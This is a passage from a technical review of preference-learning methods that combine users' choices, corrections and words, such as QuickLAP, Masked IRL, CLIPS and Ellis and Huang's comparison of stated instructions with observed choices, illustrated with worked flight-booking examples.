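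The model also performed worse because the base listener picked the wrong flight in about a quarter of the rounds, and each mistake gave the assistant false evidence about what the user had chosen. When Lin and colleagues skipped the update in those rounds, the combined model's lead over the taste-only model after six sentences rose from about 2 points to 6. They note that a booking website could let the user click on the flight, so the assistant wouldn't have to rely on the listener's guess. This might help even more than skipping did, because the assistant could then learn from the rounds it would otherwise have misread.

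### The two flights again, with a click and a sentence

In the two-flight example, the assistant has seen the user click on A, the $300 JetBlue flight. The user also says "the JetBlue one, please". Since the assistant now knows the flight, it can use the version of the formula for a user who has settled on flight i.

Suppose someone pointing to A would use this sentence with probability 0.5, whatever their tastes. Someone describing their tastes would use it with probability 0.5 under H1, 0.7 under H2, and 0.1 under H3 and H4, the hypotheses under which the user doesn't care about the airline. These numbers are made up, but a trained speaker model would produce numbers of the same kind.

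| Hypothesis (JetBlue, price) | After the click | As a pointer | As a description | Mixture, α = 0.5 | Posterior, α = 0.5 | Posterior, α = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H1 (2, −1) | 0.280 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.306 | 0.338 |
| H2 (2, 0) | 0.337 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.60 | 0.443 | 0.570 |
| H3 (0, +1) | 0.280 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.184 | 0.068 |
| H4 (0, −1) | 0.103 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.068 | 0.025 |

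For H3, the mixture is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30. Multiplying by 0.280 and dividing by the sum over all four hypotheses, 0.457, gives 0.184.

The sentence makes H1 more probable than H3. The probability that the user likes JetBlue rises from 0.62 to 0.75. The average price weight moves from −0.10 to −0.19 even though the user said nothing about price. If the user chose the flight for its airline, the assistant has less reason to think that the user likes expensive flights.

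With α = 1, the sentence has a probability of 0.5 under every hypothesis, so it doesn't change the posterior from the click. With α = 0, the probability of H3 falls to 0.068.

### Counting the same evidence twice

That steep fall may be a mistake. If H3 is true, the user wants the more expensive flight, clicks on it and may call it "the JetBlue one" only because that is the quickest way to name it. Setting α to 0 then counts that choice twice, because it treats the words as an independent opinion about airlines. Setting α to 1 avoids this but ignores anything the user did mean to say about JetBlue. The right value depends on how often people use such a sentence only to identify a flight.

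An assistant can also count the click twice by using the wrong version of the formula. Lin and colleagues' pointing term includes the probability that the user would want each flight, because their models had to predict the flight. If the assistant has already used the click to update its belief and then applies that term to the sentence, it counts the logit probability of choosing A twice. In the example, if we assume that nobody would call the Delta flight "the JetBlue one", the probability of H4 would fall to 0.031, less than half the correct value of 0.068.

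Repetition causes a similar problem over several rounds. Lin and colleagues assume that, given the weights, each sentence is independent of the ones before it. Suppose the user sees the same two flights five times, and each time makes the same choice and says the same thing. The clicks still don't separate H1 from H3, but the five sentences make H1 about 13 times as probable as H3 with α = 0.5, and 3,125 times as probable with α = 0. If the user is repeating a habitual phrase, the last four sentences add almost no evidence, so both figures are far too high.

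### Speakers who think about later choices

Lin and colleagues fixed α by hand. In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) proposed a model in which whether people point or describe depends on how many decisions the listener will make alone.

The speaker is a guide who helps tourists pick mushrooms. A mushroom's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its pattern. The tourist stands at a patch with three kinds of mushroom and may go on to other patches that the guide can't see. The guide can either give an instruction, such as to pick the spotted red mushroom, or describe a feature, such as that blue is worth −2. If H is the total number of patches, called the horizon, the value of a sentence is the average reward the tourist can expect per patch:

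U(s) = (1/H) × U_now(s) + (1 − 1/H) × U_later(s)

When the horizon H is 1, only the current patch matters, but when H is 4, later patches get three quarters of the weight. An instruction works perfectly if the mushroom it names is at the patch, but otherwise the tourist has to pick at random. In a simulation with a short horizon, the guide focused on the spotted red mushroom in front of the tourist. With a long enough horizon, the guide instead described green mushrooms, which were irrelevant at the current patch but mattered most later.

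The speaker chooses between sentences by the logit rule, with U(s) as the utility. A listener who knows H can invert this model to infer the values. A listener who doesn't know H considers every possible horizon:

P(w | s, C) ∝ P(w) × Σ_H P(s | w, C, H) × P(H)

The listener in effect estimates the speaker's horizon from each sentence. Speakers with a short horizon are more likely to give instructions, so the listener mainly infers from an instruction that this mushroom is better than the other two. A description suggests a longer horizon, so the listener can draw broader conclusions from it.

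Sumers and colleagues tested this with 99 participants, each of whom advised 28 tourists, for a total of 2,772 sentences. Participants learned the values of the features and chose sentences from drop-down menus. The tourists had one, two or four patches to visit. All but three participants used both instructions and descriptions. They preferred instructions when the tourist had only one patch to visit, and descriptions otherwise.

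The researchers then gave each sentence to several listeners and calculated the average reward each would earn at future patches, where the maximum is about 1.75. A listener that interpreted sentences literally earned 0.79. Two that assumed a fixed horizon earned 0.83 and 0.91, one that was given the true horizon earned 0.93, and one that inferred the horizon earned 0.94. The last difference is statistically significant but tiny. It probably arose because participants didn't follow the theory exactly, so the horizon they acted on was not always the true one. When the listeners went on to learn by trial and error, the one that was given the horizon did slightly better.

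Most of the gain over the literal listener came from instructions, which reveal little about general tastes when taken literally. Participants were also more honest than the speaker in the model, who cares only about the tourist's reward and would sometimes exaggerate by saying a +1 feature is worth +2. Participants regularly gave the true value instead, so a listener can take their descriptions more literally than the theory implies.

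For a flight assistant, α therefore depends on what users expect. Someone who thinks they are booking a single flight has little reason to explain their tastes. If the assistant tells them that it will book the next five flights on its own, they will probably say more about their tastes and point to particular flights less often. However, the menus made it obvious whether a sentence was an instruction or a description, whereas "the JetBlue one, please" could be either.

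### Asking which features mattered

An assistant can avoid some of this guesswork by asking the user why they made a choice. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) combined ordinary comparisons between two options with questions about each feature in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. For the two flights, the assistant would ask which flight, which airline and which price the user prefers. If the user picks A but prefers B's price, the assistant has evidence against H3 that it could not get from any number of clicks on the same pair.

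The method trains one set of weights on both kinds of answer by minimising a joint loss:

loss = (1 − λ) × loss on options + λ × loss on features

Each loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logit model gives to the user's answers, so it is large when that probability is low. This works because utility is a sum, so the model can calculate a separate utility for each feature. Of the values Peng and colleagues tried for λ, 0.5 consistently worked best.

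They also asked users to say which features mattered, and assumed that any feature a user didn't mention was irrelevant to that comparison. The program then generates new comparisons by swapping the values of the unmentioned features. If the user picks the $300 JetBlue flight over the $200 Delta flight and mentions only the airline, the program adds a comparison in which JetBlue costs $200 and Delta costs $300, and records JetBlue as the preferred flight. In the two-flight example, this generated comparison lowers the probability of H3 from 0.280 to 0.105.

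The invented answers can be wrong. Suppose a user with weights of 2 on JetBlue and −1 on price picks JetBlue at $200 over Delta at $500, and mentions only the airline. After the swap, JetBlue costs $500 and Delta $200, and this user would prefer Delta. Peng and colleagues limit these errors by using only values from the original pair, so the program doesn't treat price as irrelevant in general.

In simulations with mushrooms that had six features, the full method needed fewer comparisons to learn accurate weights than a method that used only the choices between mushrooms. Removing either the feature questions or the swaps made the full method somewhat worse. The full method helped most when only one of the six features mattered, probably because the swaps are then nearly always correct.

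Peng and colleagues also reused 20 sets of weights from FlightPref, along with the messages people had written about them. GPT-4 read each message and marked which of the eight features were relevant. The full method again learned faster than learning from comparisons alone. This test is closer to the situation of an assistant that sees both what a user chooses and what they say, although the program generated the choices from the assigned weights.

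Finally, 36 people answered questions about mushrooms, again with assigned preferences, and their answers produced the same pattern as the simulations. Those who described the important features did not report significantly more difficulty or frustration than those who only compared mushrooms, and did not take significantly longer. But groups of 12 are too small to reliably detect a moderate difference in effort.

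Wojtowicz and colleagues later turned the procedure around by having people correct the program's own suggestions about their tastes.

### Inferring goals from actions and instructions

The same approach works when the hypotheses are goals instead of weights. *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) presents CLIPS, a system that infers a person's goal from their actions and instructions.

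For every possible goal, CLIPS computes a plan for the person and the assistant together. It uses the logit rule to calculate how probable the person's actions are under that plan. It assumes that the person picks a few important steps from the plan and puts them into words. A language model estimates how probable the person's sentence is as a wording of those steps. Multiplying the two likelihoods by the prior gives the posterior over goals.

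CLIPS has no term for taste, so a sentence is evidence about the goal only through the plan. The sentence still adds information to the actions, because people usually ask for help with steps that nobody has taken yet. In one problem, the person asks for a red key when there are three. Their route shows which gem the person wants, and therefore which key they need.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested CLIPS on 30 problems in a puzzle game with four possible goals and 25 problems in a simulated household. The table gives the average probability that each version assigned to the true goal.

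| Evidence | Puzzle game | Household |
|---|---|---|
| Actions and instructions | 0.74 | 0.63 |
| Instructions only | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 |

Human raters averaged 0.67 on the puzzle game. Combining the sources helped much more here than in FlightPref, where both came from one sentence. The researchers also designed the problems to vary how much the actions and the instructions revealed, so the size of the gain depends partly on their choice of problems.

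CLIPS updates its estimate of the person's goal based only on what the person does. Earlier systems of this kind mistakenly treated the assistant's own actions as evidence too, so an assistant that hadn't moved yet might infer that the person had a goal they didn't need help with. Similarly, a flight assistant shouldn't treat a flight it booked on its own as evidence that the user likes such flights.

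### Later work

CLIPS needs a complete list of goals. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) removes this requirement for a robot that helps someone cook. A language model proposes dishes based on the person's stated wishes and actions so far, and scores how well each dish fits. The robot uses similar scores to choose its next step, and asks a question when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption.

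In 967 simulated cooking sessions, the robot took an average of 4.9 unnecessary steps when it asked no questions, compared with between 11 and 13 for the methods that used only words or only actions. But its best guess about the dish was right 57.5% of the time, hardly more than the 56.7% of the best words-only method, so most of the reduction in unnecessary steps may have come from better planning. Asking roughly two questions per session raised the accuracy to between 75% and 79%, depending on the language model. The questions therefore helped identify the dish far more than combining words with actions did.

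*Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026) is closer to CLIPS. The robot keeps a list of candidate goals, but it uses a language model instead of a planner to predict what the person would do under each goal. It compares these predictions with the person's actions to update its belief about the goal, and updates that belief again when the person sends a message.

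Later work on the flight task has mostly dropped the user's sentences. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the assistant only the user's choices. After five rounds with simulated users, an ideal Bayesian assistant recommended the right flight 81% of the time, compared with 37% to 58% for language models from 2024 and 2025 without special training. Tsvilodub and colleagues later examined one of the models trained to imitate the ideal assistant. They could read a belief about the user's weights from its middle layers, and changing that belief partly changed the model's recommendations. *Value of Information* (2026) brought some language back by letting the assistant ask multiple-choice questions, and combined the answers with past choices to estimate the user's preferences.

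Qiu and colleagues also tested their assistants on 500 people with preferences of their own. Participants stated what they liked about each feature, then chose between flights five times. Every assistant that had done well with simulated users, including the ideal one, was much less accurate with these people, because their choices didn't always match what they had said. This problem could not appear in FlightPref, because the assigned weights determined both what its customers were supposed to want and which flight was correct.

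## Combining both sources with a language model as interpreter

For the flight game, Lin and colleagues had to train a speaker model on sentences from that game. An assistant for hotels or groceries would need new sentences and more training. *QuickLAP* (Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues, 2025) avoids this work by using a general-purpose language model. The model estimates from a sentence how the speaker wants the weights to change, rather than calculating how probable the sentence is under different weights. A statistical update then treats that estimate as a noisy measurement.

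QuickLAP is designed for robots and partly automated cars. A driver who sees the car heading for a traffic cone can turn the wheel and say "stay away from the cones" at the same time, and the car uses both to estimate the driver's preference weights.

### Why a correction counts as a choice

When the driver turns the wheel, there are two paths to compare: the one the car had planned and the one the driver put it on. The driver could have left the plan alone, so the correction is a choice between the two. QuickLAP gives it the probability

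P(correction | w) ∝ exp(w·ΔΦ − λ × effort)

where ΔΦ is the features of the corrected path minus those of the planned path. The product w·ΔΦ is therefore the difference in utility between the paths, as in the logit choice model. The effort is the squared distance between the paths, and the constant λ sets how reluctant people are to make large corrections. Since the effort doesn't depend on the weights, it drops out when the program estimates them.

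A flight assistant gets the same kind of evidence when the user replaces a flight it proposed. Suppose the assistant starts with a weight of 0 on JetBlue and −1 on price. It proposes flight B, the $200 Delta flight, and the user switches to flight A, the $300 JetBlue flight. A is one unit higher than B on both features, so ΔΦ is 1 for each.

A correction is as ambiguous as a click. When a driver steers away from a cone, the car may also move off the centre of its lane and closer to a puddle, and the turn of the wheel doesn't show which of these changes the driver wanted.

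*UPSHIFT* (2026) extends the idea to chats by assuming that users who ask for a change are trying to get a response they will like better. This assumption holds only on average, because a follow-up message may move on to the next part of the task. The method therefore pools many follow-up messages before drawing conclusions about the user.

### Turning a sentence into a mask, a shift and a confidence

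QuickLAP calls the language model twice. The first call returns a relevance mask that marks each feature as relevant (1) or irrelevant (0) to the sentence. The second returns a proposed shift, μ, for each weight and a confidence between 0 and 1. For "stay away from the cones", the first call would mark the distance to cones as relevant, and the second would return a large shift with high confidence. For "stay away!" next to a cone and a puddle, the first call might mark both as relevant, and the second might return smaller shifts with less confidence.

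A sentence doesn't indicate the scale of the weights, so the prompt includes the current weights and an instruction to shift them by at most 6. Both prompts also include how much the correction changed each feature.

The mask and the confidence then determine how far each weight can move. The prior for a weight is a Gaussian around its current value. Its precision, Λ, is one divided by the variance. In the experiments, Λ is about 1 for a relevant feature and about a million for an irrelevant one, which keeps that weight almost fixed. The variance given to the words is

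σ² = k² (1 − c)² / (c + ε)²

where c is the confidence, k is 1.2 in the experiments and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. A confidence of 0.79 gives a variance of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.27 gives about 10.

### The update rule

Let δ be the change in one weight. Adding up the logarithms of the prior and the two likelihoods gives

log P(δ | correction, words) = δΔΦ − (Λ/2)δ² − (μ − δ)² / (2σ²) + constant

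The term δΔΦ comes from the correction. The prior contributes a penalty for changing the weight at all, and the words contribute a penalty for departing from the proposed shift. The most probable change is the one at which the derivative is zero:

ΔΦ − Λδ + (μ − δ)/σ² = 0

Solving for δ gives QuickLAP's update rule:

δ = (σ²ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

This is a weighted average of the change the correction alone would make to the weight, ΔΦ/Λ, and the change the words alone suggest, μ. The words get a share of 1/(Λσ² + 1), and the correction gets the rest.

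Suppose the user who switched to flight A also says "I'd rather fly JetBlue". The language model marks only the airline as relevant and proposes a shift of 0.5. With Λ = 1 and ΔΦ = 1, the JetBlue weight rises by 0.6/1.1 = 0.55 if σ² is 0.1, and by 10.5/11 = 0.95 if σ² is 10.

| Evidence used | JetBlue weight | Price weight |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0 | −1 |
| Correction alone | 1 | 0 |
| Correction and words, σ² = 0.1 | 0.55 | −1 |
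| Correction and words, σ² = 10 | 0.95 | −1 |

The correction alone raises both weights by 1, so the assistant would book JetBlue at any fare. The mask prevents this by holding the price weight at −1. After one correction, the assistant would still propose the Delta flight, because a weight of 0.55 or 0.95 on JetBlue doesn't make up for the extra $100. If the user repeats the correction and the sentence, the weight rises to 1.09 or 1.91 and the assistant switches to JetBlue.

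The rule is simpler than the logit model because it leaves out the formula's denominator. Under the logit model, a choice that the current weights already predict barely changes them, whereas under this rule every correction changes the weights by the full amount. This probably does little harm in a car that replans after each correction, since a satisfied driver stops correcting it.

A more serious problem is that the update treats the words and the correction as separate evidence, even though the language model receives the correction as input when it generates μ. The correction can therefore count twice, once through ΔΦ and again through μ.

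QuickLAP also caps each proposed shift at five times the change that the correction made to that feature. If the correction didn't change a feature, the cap is zero, so nothing the user says can move its weight. If both flights left at noon and the user added "and never book me a 6 a.m. flight", the assistant would learn nothing about early flights. The cap keeps the car's estimates stable, but a flight assistant would lose one of the main advantages of words, that they can cover features on which the options don't differ.

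### What QuickLAP gained from each source

Abi Nader and colleagues first tested QuickLAP with a simulated driver who had fixed weights. On the road with a cone and a puddle, for example, the weight was 20 for keeping away from cones and 1 for keeping away from puddles. The driver made four corrections, accompanied by one of six sentences that ranged from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone". The researchers rescaled the learned weights and the driver's weights to the same length, so that only their relative sizes mattered, and then measured the squared error.

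| Road | Corrections alone | Corrections and mask | Full QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 |
| Several cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 |

QuickLAP reduced the average error over all four roads by 59%, from 0.514 to 0.209, and the mask alone accounted for almost half of that improvement. The error fell by 87% on the cone-and-puddle road, but by only 23% on the three-lane road. Clearer sentences helped more. The average error was 0.167 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.277 with "Be careful", though even the vague warning was much better than none.

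The researchers also tested a "language only" version, which applies the language model's proposed shift and leaves the correction out of the formula. It did about as well as the full method, with an error of 0.202 against 0.206 on the four-lane road and 0.043 against 0.044 in a simulated robot-arm task.

This near tie does not show that words were enough, because the prompt in the "language only" version also included how the correction had changed each feature. When the researchers removed that information, the error rose considerably because the language model could no longer determine what "Be careful" referred to. The version is better described as a language model that combines both sources without the formula, and in simulation, adding the formula barely improved the results.

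A pilot study with 12 expert users of the robot arm gave a similar result. There was no such tie in a study with 15 non-experts, who used a steering wheel to teach a simulated car a way of driving they had just watched. QuickLAP had significantly lower error than the language-only version (p = 0.015) and corrections alone (p = 0.040). Participants also ranked it above both, though they didn't find it significantly easier to use.

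Abi Nader and colleagues attribute the difference to how people talk. The simulated sentences were about things the car had features for, such as obstacles. Real participants said things like "move to the right lane", and no feature measured which lane the car was in. When the language model has low confidence in its reading of such a sentence, the full method relies mainly on the correction, while the language-only version has nothing else to rely on. The explanation fits the formula, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because there were only 15 participants and each tried each method on only one road.

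### Teaching a reward what to ignore

QuickLAP adjusts the weights on a given list of features. *Masked IRL* also uses a language model to mark what is relevant, but it has no such list. Its robot carries a mug of coffee across a table, and a neural network computes the reward directly from the user's instruction and 19 numbers that describe the scene, such as the positions of the robot's hand, a laptop and a person.

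With so many inputs and few demonstrations, such a network easily learns accidental patterns. If a demonstrated path curves around the laptop and happens to pass close to the person, the network may conclude that the user wants the mug near the person. An instruction such as "stay away from the laptop" makes most of the scene irrelevant, and the training objective uses this:

J = L_demo + λ L_mask

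L_demo is the negative logarithm of the probability that the logit model gives to the demonstrated paths. L_mask is the average over demonstrations of

Σ_s Σ_j (1 − m_j) |r(s with part j changed) − r(s)|

where s runs over the moments of the path, j over the 19 numbers, and r is the reward for the given instruction. The mask m_j is 1 if the language model considers number j relevant and 0 if not. The program adds random noise to each irrelevant number in turn and penalises the network if the reward changes.

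The reward in the flight example is a simple sum of weighted features, so changing an irrelevant feature would change the reward in proportion to that feature's weight, and the penalty would pull the weight towards zero. QuickLAP's mask instead holds an irrelevant weight at its current value. If a user who minds paying says only "I'd rather fly JetBlue", QuickLAP would leave the price weight at −1, while the penalty would push the assistant towards ignoring price. Ignoring price makes sense if the instruction fully describes what the user wants, but not if it is a small correction to an estimate that is already good.

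A simpler way to ignore part of the scene is to delete it by setting its number to zero in the network's input. With correct masks, deletion also beat a network trained without any mask. But when GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced the masks, deletion did poorly, especially as the number of demonstrations grew. If the mask wrongly deletes the laptop's position, the network can't learn to avoid the laptop from any number of demonstrations. With the penalty, the reward can still depend on the laptop if this explains the demonstrations well enough to outweigh the penalty, so further demonstrations can correct the language model's mistakes.

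The researchers measured how often each network picked the better of two unseen paths. The network without a mask needed up to 4.7 times as many demonstrations to do as well as Masked IRL, and the one with deletion needed up to a third more.

### Using demonstrations to clarify vague instructions

Accurate masks depend on clear instructions, but people often leave out the object ("stay away") or the relation ("table"). For these cases, Masked IRL gives a language model the vague instruction, the demonstration and the shortest path between the same two points. The model then generates a fuller instruction that would explain why the two paths differ. If the demonstrated path stays farther from the table than the shortest path does, "stay away" becomes "stay away from the table".

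GPT-5 recovered the intended instruction 76.4% of the time. Random guessing would be right about a third of the time when the object was missing, since there were three objects, and half the time when the relation was missing. Clarification made the masks more selective. Of the parts they marked as relevant, 53% were relevant with vague instructions, 71% after clarification, and 79% with instructions that were clear from the start. After clarification, the share of relevant parts that the masks caught fell slightly, from 91% to 88%. These tests covered only six preferences, each about a single object, so they don't show how well the method would handle an instruction about several things at once.

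For a test with a physical robot, two experts guided the arm by hand through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. The researchers measured regret, the amount of true reward the robot loses by following the learned reward instead of the true one. The language model's masks lowered regret by 44.8% compared with the network without a mask, about three quarters of the 59.4% reduction from correct masks.

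### When the list of features is wrong

A user may care about something that the assistant doesn't measure. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) presents FLEX, which revises its list of features based on the user's words and sets their weights from demonstrations. When someone says "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model adds a feature for the distance to the laptop and writes code to compute it. It then generalises the feature to all electronic devices and removes features that no longer seem relevant, such as the distance to a bowl.

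The researchers scored the resulting behaviour from 0 for the worst possible path to 1 for the best. On seven simple navigation problems, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored as low as 0.59, and one that could only remove them scored as low as 0.43.

FLEX deliberately uses only part of what people say. For example, "Stay even further away from the laptop" shows that the current weight is too small, but FLEX learns only that distance to the laptop matters. The generalisation step also relies on common sense, which fails for people with unusual tastes. Someone who avoids one airline because of a lost suitcase doesn't necessarily dislike all budget airlines.

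A language model can also write the initial list of features. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' study of films and moral dilemmas, a language model wrote reasons for choosing each option, grouped the reasons into ten features, such as "emotional depth" for films, and compared the options on each feature. For people who gave no feedback in words, weights on these features predicted held-out choices better than weights on ten random combinations of the options' underlying data. The gain was 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Both gains are larger than those from letting users confirm or edit statements about their tastes, so choosing good features may matter more than collecting extra feedback.

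Of the recent methods, this one comes closest to fitting explicit weights to a person's own choices and words. But participants edited suggested statements, so the method has not yet handled open conversation.

### Other quantities a language model can supply

A mask can discount a feature without removing it entirely. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) start from demonstrations in which the user attended to some features and neglected others. Their program keeps the estimated weights for the features the user taught well and assumes nothing about the neglected ones. For features that may be irrelevant, it centres the prior on zero and makes it narrower the higher the probability of irrelevance a language model assigns. The robot then asks the user to choose between pairs of paths that differ mainly on the neglected features.

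In simulation, this prior beat one taken directly from the demonstrations by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. The language model bases its estimates on a description of the task, but it could also use what the user has said.

*LILO* (2025) uses a language model to read everything the user has said and predict which of two outcomes they would prefer, repeating this for many pairs. A Gaussian process, a flexible statistical model that also quantifies its uncertainty, then estimates the user's utility from these predictions. One comment such as "I'd pay $50 to skip a stop" could determine the predictions for many pairs of flights. But the user never made these choices themselves, and if the model misreads the comment, the same error would affect all the predictions.

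*CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026) limits such damage in a system that helps people find an AI model that suits them. A user's comment adds a bonus or penalty to an option's utility, and a fixed bound keeps this adjustment from outweighing what the user's choices show.

Abi Nader and colleagues decided it wasn't feasible to model how people choose among all possible sentences. *Where and What* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the problem smaller, using a new form of the speaker model from the previous section. Its shopping assistant, SiPeR, first reduces each message to a short record of what the user is asking for. For every item in view, a fine-tuned language model then estimates how probable that record would be if the user liked the item and how probable it would be if they disliked it. SiPeR recommends the items with the highest ratio of the first probability to the second.

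Suppose a shopper looks at a pair of jeans and says "the size is right, but do you have anything else?" Someone who doesn't want the jeans is more likely to say this, so the jeans' ratio falls, even though the shopper said nothing bad about them. On a set of simulated shopping dialogues, SiPeR's first recommendation was right 38.8% of the time, compared with 31.9% without this step. But SiPeR estimates no weights, so what it learns about one pair of trousers doesn't carry over to shoes or flights in a way that can be checked.

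### Putting everything in a prompt

The simplest method is to put the user's messages and past choices in a prompt, list the current options, and ask a language model which one the user would want. Nobody has to define features or choose a prior. The model can also use remarks that don't fit a feature list, such as "my sister's wedding is on Saturday morning".

The available comparisons mostly favour adding some structure. FLEX tested a single prompt that contained the user's correction, a demonstration and the current features, and asked for the full revised list of features. The prompt scored 0.99 on a problem that required both adding and removing a feature, but 0.64 on a simpler one that required only adding a feature. Because success wasn't clearly related to difficulty, it's hard to know when to trust the result. SiPeR also did better than a version of the same system that was asked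 directly to judge the user's preferences. In Arcanjo and colleagues' tests, predicting choices from a prompt was up to 18 points less accurate than updating an explicit prior.

These experiments used GPT-4o or small open-weight models, which are far behind the best models of late 2026. A current model would probably make fewer of these mistakes, and in the language-only version of QuickLAP, even GPT-4o combined the two sources about as well as a formula when the sentences were clear. The argument for an explicit update therefore depends more on whether people can check the estimate and how it behaves when the evidence is unclear than on accuracy in easy cases.

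### Inspectability, calibration and data needs

| | QuickLAP | Masked IRL | Prompt alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people can inspect | weights, mask, shifts and confidence | mask and clarified instruction | the model's explanation |
| How it handles uncertainty about the words | confidence score for each feature | no score, but demonstrations can outweigh the mask | no explicit rule |
| What it needs in advance | a list of features | demonstrations of many preferences | nothing |

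QuickLAP is the easiest of the three to check. In the flight example with σ² = 0.1, the JetBlue weight rose by 0.55, of which 0.45 came from the words and 0.09 from the correction. An assistant could report this to the user, who could then say that the remark about JetBlue applied only to this trip. Masked IRL's mask is just as readable, but its reward is a neural network without separate weights. A prompted model can give reasons for its choice, but those reasons may not be the ones that produced it. Tsvilodub and colleagues had to examine such a model's internal layers to find a belief about the weights.

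The proposed shifts and confidence scores are easy to read but can still be wrong. QuickLAP's formula assumes that the shifts are right on average and that the scores reflect how far off the shifts tend to be. Abi Nader and colleagues didn't test these assumptions directly, but they suggest doing so by deliberately altering the scores or by using labelled examples to adjust them.

QuickLAP's confidence scores may be too high, since Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen a language model's stated ranges about 16-fold. If QuickLAP's scores are off to the same degree, the standard deviation should be 16 times larger and the variance 256 times larger, or 25.6 instead of 0.1. The words should then have had a share of 4% in the flight example instead of 91%. The two tasks are different, so the actual error could be much smaller, but the example shows how strongly the result can depend on a number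 that nobody has checked.

SiPeR's likelihoods carry the same risk. Masked IRL avoids asking for a confidence score, but it then treats a doubtful mask the same as a certain one. Merker and colleagues' graded version would improve on this, provided the language model's estimates of relevance are reliable.

The methods also need very different amounts of data. QuickLAP can learn from one correction and one sentence, without training on the task, though someone has to define features that cover what users care about. In its main simulation, Masked IRL first trained on 40 preferences with up to 10 demonstrations each. A company with many customers could collect that much, and the trained network can then interpret instructions from new users. A personal assistant that starts with one user and no history would have to begin with a prompt or a method like QuickLAP.

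## Deciding how far to trust each source

An assistant that learns preferences from both what people say and what they choose needs a weight for each. Lin and colleagues set the weights by hand, while QuickLAP takes them from a language model's confidence scores, which nobody has checked. Another way to set the weights would be to test whether an assistant given only people's statements predicts their later choices better than one given only their earlier choices.

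### A direct comparison

In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) ran this test with 267 adults in the United States. Each participant made 13 choices between pairs of lotteries, then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose lotteries for them, with their own choices still in view. Their bonuses could depend on the agents' decisions, so they had a reason to write carefully. Finally, they made 13 new choices, and the researchers scored the agents against these. Participants didn't know about the scoring, so they had no reason to make the new choices fit their instructions.

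The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The table shows how often they predicted the new choices correctly.

| What the agent received | New choices predicted (%) |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65 |
| Two easy choices | 68 |
| The person's written instructions | 71 |
| A description Claude wrote from the 13 choices | 73 |
| All 13 choices | 74 |

An agent that knows nothing about the person still gets 65% right because people agree on many lotteries. The instructions added 6 percentage points to that, and the choices added 9. The difference is statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a decision out of 13. Accuracy was higher with the choices than with the instructions on every type of question: 99% against 95% on easy ones, 69% against 66% on hard ones, and 70% against 66% on ones that tend to make people inconsistent.

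Ellis and Huang also fitted a standard economic model to each person's 13 choices, with one number for how much the person dislikes risk and a logit rule for mistakes. It predicted 75% of the new choices, about the same as Claude, so Claude probably used most of the information in the 13 choices.

Two choices were enough to match the written instructions, but only if they came from the hard questions or the ones that tend to produce inconsistent choices. In an easy question, one lottery is clearly better, so nearly everyone picks it whatever their taste for risk. That choice is therefore almost equally likely under all weights and barely changes the posterior.

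The test somewhat favored choices, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. In two cases, they were the same lotteries with prizes ten times as large. An assistant that has watched someone book short domestic flights has less relevant evidence when it has to book a long international one. General instructions might carry over better, but this experiment can't show whether they do.

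### Why the instructions did worse

The descriptions that Claude wrote from people's choices did significantly better than people's own instructions and about as well as the choices themselves, so a text can hold nearly all the useful information in 13 choices. Ellis and Huang conclude that people have trouble putting their preferences into words. Participants' instructions averaged 239 characters, and Claude's descriptions averaged 1,546. Participants also used words like "highest" and "chance" far more often than Claude, which wrote more about expected value.

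This doesn't show whether participants were unaware of what they left out or just didn't write it down. Claude's task was also different in practice, since it had only the choices to work from and had to summarise them. Not every model does this well. When Ellis and Huang repeated the analysis with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its descriptions scored 71%, no better than people's instructions. GPT-5.4 scored 74% when it read Claude's descriptions.

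An assistant can draft a description of a user's preferences from their choices and let the user correct it, instead of asking the user to write one from scratch. Wojtowicz and colleagues did something similar with single statements about taste.

### Who is better served by which source

Choices gave better predictions for 46% of participants and instructions for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Some of this variation is luck, because with 13 test questions, one extra correct prediction is enough to rank one agent above the other.

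Each agent's accuracy depends partly on how consistent a person's choices are. Suppose someone prefers a sure $30 to an 80% chance of $40, but also prefers a 20% chance of $40 to a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so a person who weighs each prize by its probability should not switch. Many people do, as the economist Maurice Allais pointed out in the 1950s. Ellis and Huang's first 13 questions gave each participant four opportunities for such reversals. Among people who never reversed, the two agents did about equally well. Each reversal lowered the accuracy of the agent with instructions by 4.1 points and that of the agent with choices by 2.6. Ellis and Huang suggest that people who reverse have more complicated preferences, which are hard to describe but still affect their choices.

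Participants also decided which of the two agents should act for them. Where the choice made a difference, 56% picked the better agent, which is not significantly better than chance. People who chose the agent with their instructions expected it to do better, but on average it did worse. Those who chose the other agent were right on average but greatly overestimated its lead. An assistant can therefore check which source has better predicted a user's recent choices, though it would need more than a handful of choices to tell, and it shouldn't rely on asking the user which source to trust.

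### What stated priorities track

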